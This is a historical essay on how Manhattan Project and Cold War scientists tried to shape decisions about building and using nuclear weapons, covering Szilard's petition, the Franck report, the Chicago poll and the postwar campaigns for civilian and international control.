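Belfield's second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959, which might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks trying to prevent such an attack. He and a colleague,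 both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, against about forty American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing. Ellsberg eventually concluded that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working so hard on the wrong problem.

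Belfield thinks the scare brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. That seems too strong a claim about when the missiles were developed, because the United States attempted its first test flight in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test and the expert report that announced the gap that November. The scare can better explain how many missiles the United States built and how quickly. Even there, RAND's analysts relied on forecasts from the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency. Army and Navy analysts disagreed with those forecasts but had little influence.

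The case is better evidence of how insiders go wrong than of how much they matter. RAND's staff were clever, sincere and used to blunt argument, but they all relied on the same secret numbers. Ellsberg came to think that his access to secrets had misled him. The correction was so secret that many people went on believing in the missile gap, and the missile programme didn't slow down even after the estimate changed.

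### How much the scientists' advocacy mattered

Einstein's letter achieved little. Ord describes the resulting committee, led by the government scientist Lyman Briggs, as badly run and short of resources. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

A British report made much more difference. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum had led Britain to set up a group of scientists, the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Briggs received a copy and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He took the results to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and they both pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October.

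This suggests that Szilard and Einstein were fairly replaceable, since the British work would probably have reached Washington without them. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, rightly warns that we can't know what would have happened without one person. But even if the two were replaceable, that does little to weaken Belfield's argument, which is about scientists as a group. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant were scientists too, and fear of a German bomb was central to the British case. If all of them had kept quiet, it is hard to see who would have told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible.

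Officials still had to decide to pay for the bomb, and they had their own reasons to fear Germany. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker, the leading historian of the German project, finds it hard to imagine the American government investing so much without credible reports of that project. He thinks that without the German threat there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945. His view supports Belfield on this point.

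A delay of several years seems likely, but a full decade is close to a guess. The Americans pursued two kinds of bomb at once, and the uranium bomb took most of the money. The other used plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. By the end of 1945 the main plutonium plant and the Los Alamos laboratory had together cost about $464 million, roughly a quarter of the whole project's cost. A peacetime government could have built a plutonium bomb for much less than the United States spent, although nobody knew in 1942 that this route would work. Britain, a much poorer country, tested a bomb in 1952, helped by what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

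Szilard also pushed in the opposite direction. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was good for reactors, and persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. The Germans did reject graphite, so they depended on the alternative, heavy water, from a vulnerable plant in Norway. But Soviet physicists published a good measurement of graphite in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. That summer two Americans published the discovery that pointed German physicists to plutonium anyway, so one team's decision to publish undid much of Szilard's work.

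### What they could have known

In 1940 nobody could have been sure that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, used the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have built. They concluded that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, though they call the chance of success very low. Szilard and Frisch had no such study, and even a very low chance of Hitler alone having the bomb would have been reason enough for them to work on one.

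Later signs were more reassuring. Peierls read German physics journals during the first few years of the war and saw no trace of a crash programme. Prominent German physicists were still publishing on other subjects, which they would hardly have had time for if they were building a bomb. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a wartime book on cosmic rays by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist. In 1940, the Soviet scientists had already guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names were disappearing from American journals.

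None of this was proof. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that suggested the Germans did not know a decisive point, but he warned that they might be faking ignorance. Better intelligence could have helped, yet Ord finds that Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings. This was a poor choice, because finding out whether Germany was building huge factories would have cost very little compared with building such factories in Tennessee.

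By 1944, news that Germany had no bomb could hardly have stopped the project. Popp and colleagues think it had too much money and momentum behind it to be cancelled, and the war with Japan was still going on. Joseph Rotblat left late that year after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. Joining in 1940 was a reasonable bet, but it is harder to defend how few of the scientists who made it reconsidered once their reason for joining had gone.

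Nobody knows whether a later bomb would have been safer. Belfield is right that Stalin was a serious obstacle to international control, and that a bomb invented in peacetime might not have been dropped on a city. But it might have arrived during a Cold War, with several countries close to having one and no memory of Hiroshima to frighten them. Teller argued in July 1945 that using the bomb might help people see how terrible it was, though most of his colleagues feared that using it would set a precedent. Ord thinks both effects were real and does not know which was stronger.

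### The Germans who may have held back

The American scientists showed that insiders can speed up a project, while some of the Germans later claimed to have slowed theirs down. After Germany's surrender, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. The scientists were at first reluctant to believe the news of Hiroshima. Then Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, said they had not built a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, on principle. Hahn replied that he didn't believe that. Erich Bagge, another of the ten, said privately that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for everyone.

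Heisenberg's remarks were mixed. He said he had been glad "at the bottom of my heart" to work on a reactor instead of a bomb. He also said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men, which sounds more like fear of promising too much. Walker treats the conversations as the start of a legend, created by men who now had to justify having worked for Hitler's state. In a later interview Heisenberg went further, saying that his group had deliberately avoided a large bomb effort and kept control of the work for that purpose.

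Popp and de Klerk largely believe him, but they base their case on what the project did not do. Nobody studied how a bomb would work. Germany seized hundreds of tonnes of uranium compounds from Belgium, but its physicists used none of this material. In 1940 the chemist Paul Harteck planned an experiment that might have demonstrated a chain reaction. According to a recent calculation, he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide, but Heisenberg and Army Ordnance sent him 185 kilograms. In 1942 Speer offered to build large cyclotrons, which physicists needed to make and study the first traces of plutonium, but Heisenberg declined. Popp and de Klerk conclude that so many delays must reflect a strategy, and that Army Ordnance shared this strategy because it did not want politicians to force it into an expensive project.

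But a low-priority project in a frightened country would have looked much the same. The work kept the scientists out of the army, so they had good reason not to promise a weapon they might fail to deliver. One official warned them that talk of a bomb could get them locked up. They were also rivals who did not trust one another. Harteck, at least, had not tried to hide the danger. In April 1939 he wrote to Army Ordnance that fission might make a powerful explosive. He later explained the letter by saying that there had been hardly any money for research.

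In 2023 Popp and de Klerk counted the choice of heavy water over graphite among the suspicious delays, but in a 2026 paper with Reed they called that choice correct, because the graphite available in Germany was too impure. They were also more cautious about motives in the later paper. They wrote that Germany could not have failed at a bomb programme because it never started one, and that we will never know why its physicists showed so little curiosity about bombs. Their disagreement with Walker is now fairly narrow. Both sides agree that the German state never made a large effort, but Walker thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had, and Popp and colleagues think they plainly did not.

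At most, a few senior physicists declined to push for a bomb that nobody powerful was demanding. Their honest opinion that it would take too long was enough to persuade Speer not to pursue one, so they did not have to sabotage anything. We can't tell from this whether they could have resisted a minister who wanted one.

Their restraint, if that is what it was, didn't slow anyone else down either. In 1945 Paul Rosbaud, who edited a German science journal, told American investigators that Heisenberg and others had written to a few colleagues abroad at the start of the war, saying they would stick to basic research. Popp and de Klerk searched the surviving papers of a Dutch physicist who was supposed to have received one of these letters, but didn't find it.

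## Attempts by Manhattan Project scientists to influence the bomb's use

Physicists had persuaded the British and American governments to build an atomic bomb. Some of them also tried to influence what the governments did with it, but had very little success.

In October 1941, at the meeting where Roosevelt approved the larger programme, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, told him that British scientists advised on how to use a bomb as well as how to make one. Roosevelt did not want scientists in the United States to do the same, so he kept policy on the bomb for himself and a small Top Policy Group. Zachary Lerangis, in Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), lists its members as the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant.

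Bush then told the researchers not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he partly wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, two leading physicists. He had already clashed with Lawrence, who had pressed him to speed up the uranium work. Bush replied that he was "running the show", and that Lawrence could either use the agency's internal procedure or say what he liked as an outsider. Lerangis sees some sense in this, because Bush had to sift many proposals from people who all claimed that theirs were critical to the war. But Bush himself had set up the agency's forerunner in 1940 by bypassing official channels, and got Roosevelt's approval in under ten minutes.

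Ord thinks it was a large mistake to shut the researchers out, because they had thought much harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. The government could have asked for their advice without promising to follow it.

### Bohr's mission

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and became an adviser to the project's scientists. He expected an arms race if the Americans and British built the bomb without telling their Soviet ally, so he wanted them to tell Stalin about it before they used it and to offer him a share in controlling it.

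Bohr was famous enough to meet both Churchill and Roosevelt and argue for approaching the Soviets about the bomb. Churchill rejected the idea outright in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, telling Bohr that he agreed and that Churchill would probably come round. The next month, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a short secret agreement not to tell the world about the project, to keep working together on atomic weapons after the war, and to make inquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Soviets.

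Historians disagree about whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt. Ord thinks he did and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Graham Farmelo, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, writes that neither leader took Bohr's views seriously. The Hyde Park agreement fits Farmelo's account better, although Roosevelt may have given way to an ally he needed. Bohr's plan would have revealed less than Churchill feared, because Soviet spies were already passing on the project's secrets. Nobody can say whether the plan would have prevented the arms race.

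### Rotblat's departure and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project rather than try to change its policy. He asked to leave late in 1944, after the head of his team told him that the Germans had given up on a bomb. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of spying. He showed that the accusation was nonsense, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so those who might have followed him never learned his reasons.

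In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why other scientists had stayed on the project. The most common reason he had heard was curiosity, since people who had spent years on a theory wanted to see whether it worked. Some planned to wait until after the test to argue about the bomb's use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use it.

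He was judging people he had disagreed with forty years earlier, but the reasons are believable. Some of his colleagues could not have resigned anyway, because they were technically trained soldiers whom the Army had assigned to the laboratories. At least two of these soldiers later signed the petition in Chicago.

### Szilard tries the White House

In the spring of 1945 Leo Szilard, by then chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory, wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the dangers of an arms race. He told his superior, Compton, about it and was relieved that Compton hoped it would reach the President. Five minutes later, a colleague told Szilard that Roosevelt had died.

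Szilard knew nobody close to Harry Truman, the new president, so he got an appointment at the White House through some of Truman's old associates in Kansas City. But Truman sent him on to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. At Byrnes's home in South Carolina, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly, and warned of an arms race. Most experts at the time correctly thought the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb, according to Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*.

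Szilard did not persuade Byrnes, who recalled that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. According to Szilard, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

The historian Barton Bernstein wrote that Szilard often aroused annoyance and anger. But his manner can't fully explain why he failed to influence the bomb's use, because Bohr was an excellent diplomat and had no more success.

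### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

The officials had assumed from the start that they would use the bomb. On 23 April, in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves told Henry Stimson that the bomb should be decisive in ending the war sooner and would save American lives. In May, Stimson set up and chaired the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Byrnes, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy. Four project scientists formed a Scientific Panel to advise the committee: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Karl Compton's brother Arthur.

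The committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It wanted a "dual target", meaning a military installation or war plant with homes around it (reprinted in Ptak, 2008). It then asked the panel whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender.

Meanwhile, a group in Chicago under James Franck, a German refugee who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, was writing a report in favour of such a demonstration, which it finished on 11 June. Like Szilard, the group hoped to make Japan surrender without losing the moral authority that the United States would need to get international control of atomic energy after the war (Smith 1976, *Case study*). Franck took the report to Washington himself and left it at Stimson's office. Compton attached a note objecting that the group had not considered how many lives a quick end to the war might save.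 According to CERN Courier, the government classified the report top secret and released it only years later.

The panel's four members answered on 16 June. They acknowledged that some of their colleagues wanted a demonstration, while others thought that immediate use would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. The panel was closer to the second view and wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

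Consulting the panel was the closest the government came to asking the project's scientists whether to use the bomb, and the panel recommended using it. It is hard to tell how much that recommendation mattered. Stimson wrote in a 1947 article that he had reached the same conclusion independently, but Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* explains that Conant and a young assistant, McGeorge Bundy, largely wrote the article for him to head off criticism. If the panel had described a demonstration that it expected to work, Stimson might still have rejected the idea, but he would at least have found it harder to ignore than a report from Chicago.

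### The Chicago poll

In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. The section chiefs showed people five options, and each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
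| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then give a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did about three weeks later. But people on each side combined answers to get a majority. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, added the first two rows and reported in his memoirs that 61% had favoured using the bomb in a military setting. A magazine added the second and third rows in 1960 and found 72% for a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* mentions a third version,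 the total of the first three rows, in which 87% favoured some sort of military use.

All three sums are correct, but the second option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could have meant a bomb in an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base, and we don't know which the 69 people who chose it had in mind. About two-thirds of the academic staff whom Daniels set out to poll voted, a good turnout, but nobody polled the scientists at Los Alamos, who were building the bomb itself.

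### Szilard's petition

Szilard had meanwhile started a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, pointing out that many people condemned Germans for not protesting against the Nazis' crimes.

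Szilard then asked for less to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective method of warfare. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to consider his moral responsibilities first, including the danger of setting a precedent. Szilard and 69 others signed, including Eugene Wigner and the head of the biology division, but 20 of the 70 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles.

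Accounts differ on how many people signed the petition and where it went. Atomic Archive gives 88 signatures. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young researcher, went through the originals in the National Archives decades later and found about 152 names on several versions. At least 67 were from Oak Ridge, where the signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction.

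The file shows that Szilard reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, after colleagues urged him to use official channels. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to bomb Japan. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August. Groves almost certainly knew the timing. On 23 July Harrison (1945), in a telegram in the *Department of the Army Files*, had told Stimson that the attack might be possible at any time from 1 August. The route in the file differs from Ord's account, in which the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it.

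George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, put the petition in a secret file. In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, an officer on Harrison's staff, recorded the reasons. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had already been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the President was out of the country. The last reason was weak, since Stimson was back from Europe by 30 July and could have read the petition. Gest found no record that Stimson or the President commented on it.

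Nichols had recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", which he thought would help keep the scientists within official channels. But he commented that, taken together, the papers generally supported the plan to use the bomb.

Truman probably would not have changed his mind if he had read the petition. He later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected to affect events and had mainly wanted the scientists to go on record. The Allies again demanded unconditional surrender in their Potsdam Declaration of 26 July and did not mention a new weapon, as Ord points out. Japan therefore had no chance to make the informed decision that Szilard wanted.

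### What happened to the signers

Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard before Szilard had finished his petition. On 4 July 1945 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. The researcher Gene Dannen, who published the letters as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, notes that if Szilard had leaked secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

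Ord also writes that the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of the signers, but the archival evidence is less clear. Dannen found two lists in the same file as the petition that rate each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date when the person's job ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for rating people this way. But he dates the lists to late 1945 and late 1946, when many wartime scientists were going back to universities anyway, so a job's end date alone doesn't show whether Groves dismissed the signer.

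The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few of the signers went on working on weapons. Many could not get a security clearance and others objected to the work, so the weapons programme lost people who had been willing to question it.

### How secrecy kept the scientists apart

Groves told each worker only what the job required, so most of the project's employees didn't know they were making an atomic bomb and could not have signed a petition against using it. At Oak Ridge, ordinary workers saw huge quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out.

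The scientists who did know had trouble reaching one another. In the summer of 1945 the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Wigner carried the petition by hand to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until officers stopped it, arguing that it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Keeping the bomb secret was reasonable enough in wartime, but it meant that nobody could organise against its use without revealing that it existed.

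At Los Alamos, no order was needed to stop the petition. Edward Teller received a copy and asked Oppenheimer about it. Teller later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and said he was ashamed to have listened. Gest cites a historian who doubts that Teller ever disagreed with Oppenheimer about this, and that July Teller himself argued for using the bomb, which supports that doubt. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she thought the military had decided long before.

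Protest was strongest among the Chicago scientists, who had the least leverage. They had designed the reactors that made plutonium, and by 1945 that job was largely finished, so they had time to think about the future but little work to withhold. A walkout at Los Alamos that spring might have delayed the bomb, but nobody there attempted one. Even in Chicago, the petitioners never threatened to stop work.

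When Szilard tried to publish the petition in August 1945, after the war had ended, Groves's headquarters had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard that if it were published, readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

### Two officials who objected

In the spring of 1945, the committee of officers and scientists that chose targets put Kyoto, Japan's old capital, at the top of its list. Stimson, who had visited the city in the 1920s, refused to let it be bombed. Groves kept trying to put it back on the list, and in July Stimson got Truman's support at Potsdam. Stimson wrote in his diary that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war.

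Stimson clearly changed the decision by having Kyoto removed from the target list. It is less certain how much this reduced the harm, because the planners then added Nagasaki. Kyoto was a much larger city, so he probably saved lives on balance, but many of the people who died in Nagasaki would otherwise have lived.

Ralph Bard sat on the Interim Committee but had no veto. He disagreed with its advice to give no warning and explained why in a memorandum to Harrison. He resigned from his Navy post on 1 July. According to an article by Alice Kimball Smith that Gest quotes, he then saw Truman at the White House and told him that the Navy had already bottled up Japan, so a full invasion would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Bard had rank, relevant expertise and a meeting with the President, but like Szilard, he did not change the decision.

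Truman could change how the bomb was used with a single order, which Bard could not do despite all these efforts. Under the order of 25 July, crews were to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945), Groves told Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the next one might be ready in about a week. Marshall replied the same day that it was not to be released over Japan without the President's express authority, and Truman told his Cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop. As Wellerstein put it in the title of a 2025 article, Truman never ordered the use of the bombs but did order a stop to it.

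### Whether only decision-makers matter

In a report for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, Lerangis and Samo Burja argued from the scientists' failures that, in general, the only way to affect decisions reliably is to be the person who makes them. In their view, even someone with prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to the powerful can expect to be ignored. Langosco (2022), in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, was not fully convinced, but accepted the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in.

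One reply is that the scientists attempted something unusually hard, because they wanted a government at war to hold back a weapon that had cost two billion dollars and might end the fighting. Advisers do better when they ask for something officials already want. Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence, for example, had no authority either, yet they helped to bring about the decision to build the bomb. Their success is a serious problem for the strong version of the thesis because it comes from the same project. Lerangis might answer that Bush went to Roosevelt only once the British report had reached him officially, but the report's contents were still the work of scientists with no power to decide anything.

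Another reply is that officials saw the scientists as experts on making the bomb, not on using it. Byrnes clearly did, and the Scientific Panel said much the same about itself. This explains a good deal about why Szilard failed to persuade officials, but it doesn't explain why Bard failed, since he knew as much about the naval blockade as almost anyone in the discussions.

Some readers of the report attribute more of the scientists' failure to bad luck. If Roosevelt had lived a few weeks longer, he might have read Szilard's memorandum. But he had kept the researchers out of policy in 1941, and he had told Bohr he agreed with him and then signed an agreement to have him investigated. At Hyde Park, he and Churchill said only that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration", use the bomb against Japan. That is more doubt than Truman's advisers showed in 1945, but it is weak evidence that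 Roosevelt would have decided differently.

The separate failures of Bohr, Franck, Szilard and Bard can't support a general rule, because they amount to a single case. All four were trying to influence the same few men about the same weapon within about fifteen months, so whatever made one attempt fail probably contributed to the other failures. Networks of experts had more success with arms control in the early 1970s, when they had years to work and some of their members held government posts.

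Even officials with authority did not always get their way. Stimson saved Kyoto, but when he wanted to tell the Japanese that they might keep their emperor, Byrnes and Truman took that promise out of the Potsdam declaration. Lerangis thinks Bush gained influence where Szilard failed partly because Bush was willing to make deals and generally left policy to the generals and statesmen. Insiders who gain influence this way may do so by not pressing for the policies they wanted it for.

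## Scientists in American nuclear politics, 1945 to 1954

During the war, scientists who wanted to influence policy on the bomb had to write secret memoranda that officials could ignore. After Hiroshima they were famous and could speak in public. Congress had to decide who would take over the Army's nuclear laboratories and factories, and many scientists went to Washington to lobby it.

### The campaign for civilian control

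The War Department had a bill, known as May–Johnson after the two sponsors who introduced it on 3 October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission that could include military officers, and people who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers to prevent misuse. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. The scientists closest to the government supported the bill, while most of the opposition came from rank-and-file scientists, led by Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey.

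The Army had unintentionally made it easier for scientists to organise by gathering so many of them in a few laboratories. *December 1945* (Garisto 2021) describes telegrams from Chicago to Los Alamos and telephone calls from Oak Ridge to New York. Scientists at Los Alamos argued most fiercely, because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the world needed international control of atomic weapons. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

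Truman withdrew his support for May–Johnson by the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that provided for full-time commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons.

In February 1946, news of Soviet spies in Canada and the United States revived support for military control of atomic energy. Groves may have leaked the story. The scientists were easy to suspect because they had many foreign contacts and mostly left-of-centre politics. According to the notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Willie Higinbotham, who ran their Washington office, secretly met FBI agents every week and told them what another campaign group was doing.

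Truman signed the amended McMahon bill on 1 August 1946. The scientists got their civilian commission, but an added Military Liaison Committee would advise it on defence. They mostly lost on secrecy. Time's *The Congress* reported that the senators wanted to keep the "secret" of the bomb even though scientists insisted there was none. The final act restricted all information about making atomic weapons unless the commission released it, and allowed the death penalty for some people who passed it on intending to harm the United States. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

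Even civilian control was insecure. By the summer of 1947, Congress had six bills before it to return atomic energy to the Army, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. Civilians also did not build fewer bombs. With the new commission in charge of production, the American stockpile grew from under 20 in 1947 to over 100 in 1949.

The Federation of American Scientists says in *Our History* that it was instrumental in passing the act. The source is self-interested, but the claim is plausible because the President changed his mind within two months of the scientists starting to lobby. Their request was also relatively easy to grant, since an atomic programme already had broad support in Washington and they were asking only for different people to run it. McMahon had his own reasons to help, because the issue made him chairman of an important new committee. The campaign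 is therefore good evidence that insiders with public standing can change a decision, but weak evidence that the change reduced the danger. Its main benefit to safety may have been indirect, because the act gave scientists a permanent advisory committee, which they used in 1949 to oppose the far more destructive hydrogen bomb.

### International control

The campaign for civilian control took up time that the scientists might have spent on international control. Barton Bernstein, quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), wrote that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into analysing American plans for an agreement with other countries.

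Oppenheimer was an exception. In January 1946 James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, set up a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer did most of the work. The other consultants knew little or nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then drafted most of what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

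The report assumed that inspectors could not stop countries from cheating. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still do peaceful research and generate electricity. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would have a great advantage. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages.

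The plan contained a technical mistake despite the expertise behind it. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still work in a power station but not in a bomb. According to the report itself, a country with enough skill could reverse this. Groves and other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it has not proved workable since. The report was also vague about what would happen to the existing bombs.

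Oppenheimer then lost control of the plan. In March 1946 Truman made the financier Bernard Baruch the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, with power to shape policy, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In June he presented a version that took away the Soviet veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", left mining to private companies and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their uranium and about the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

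The scientists disliked the appointment but could do nothing about it. Oppenheimer was in a poor position to object because he had told Truman the previous autumn that he had blood on his own hands, and Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. The Soviet Union counterproposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

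Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking, by Baruch or anyone else, would probably not have produced an agreement. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what Stalin saw as mortal danger. Any timetable for carrying out an agreement would have left one side vulnerable before the other. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they had no other cheap way to defend Europe, and they expected to have a monopoly for years. Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb by August 1945. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the talks, said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

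Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if something much larger had changed, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They acknowledge that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the available evidence about Stalin makes it hard to believe that Oppenheimer's version would have succeeded. Oppenheimer had more influence over the text of a policy than almost any other scientist of the period, and it made little difference to the outcome.

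The scientists' appeal to the public had a similar weakness. In December 1946 Einstein endorsed a $1 million fund-raising drive to explain atomic energy to Americans. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) calls it naive to assume that people would act on the facts once they had them. Polls from September 1945 support this criticism. About 90% of Americans already doubted that their country could keep the secret of the bomb for long, yet about 70% didn't want to share it.

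### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of 1945 worked by fission. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

Scientists had changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb several times. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947. In August 1945 Oppenheimer had sent word to Byrnes that the scientists preferred not to build it "unless ordered or directed to do so by the Government", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight*. Byrnes was not persuaded, but technical problems kept the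 question from becoming urgent for four years.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the decision about whether to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an all-out effort to build it and asked for the General Advisory Committee to meet, as Time's *The Atom* recounts. Strauss presumably hoped for the committee's support. Eight of its nine members, including Oppenheimer, the chair, met in Washington at the end of the month, and none would endorse Strauss's proposal.

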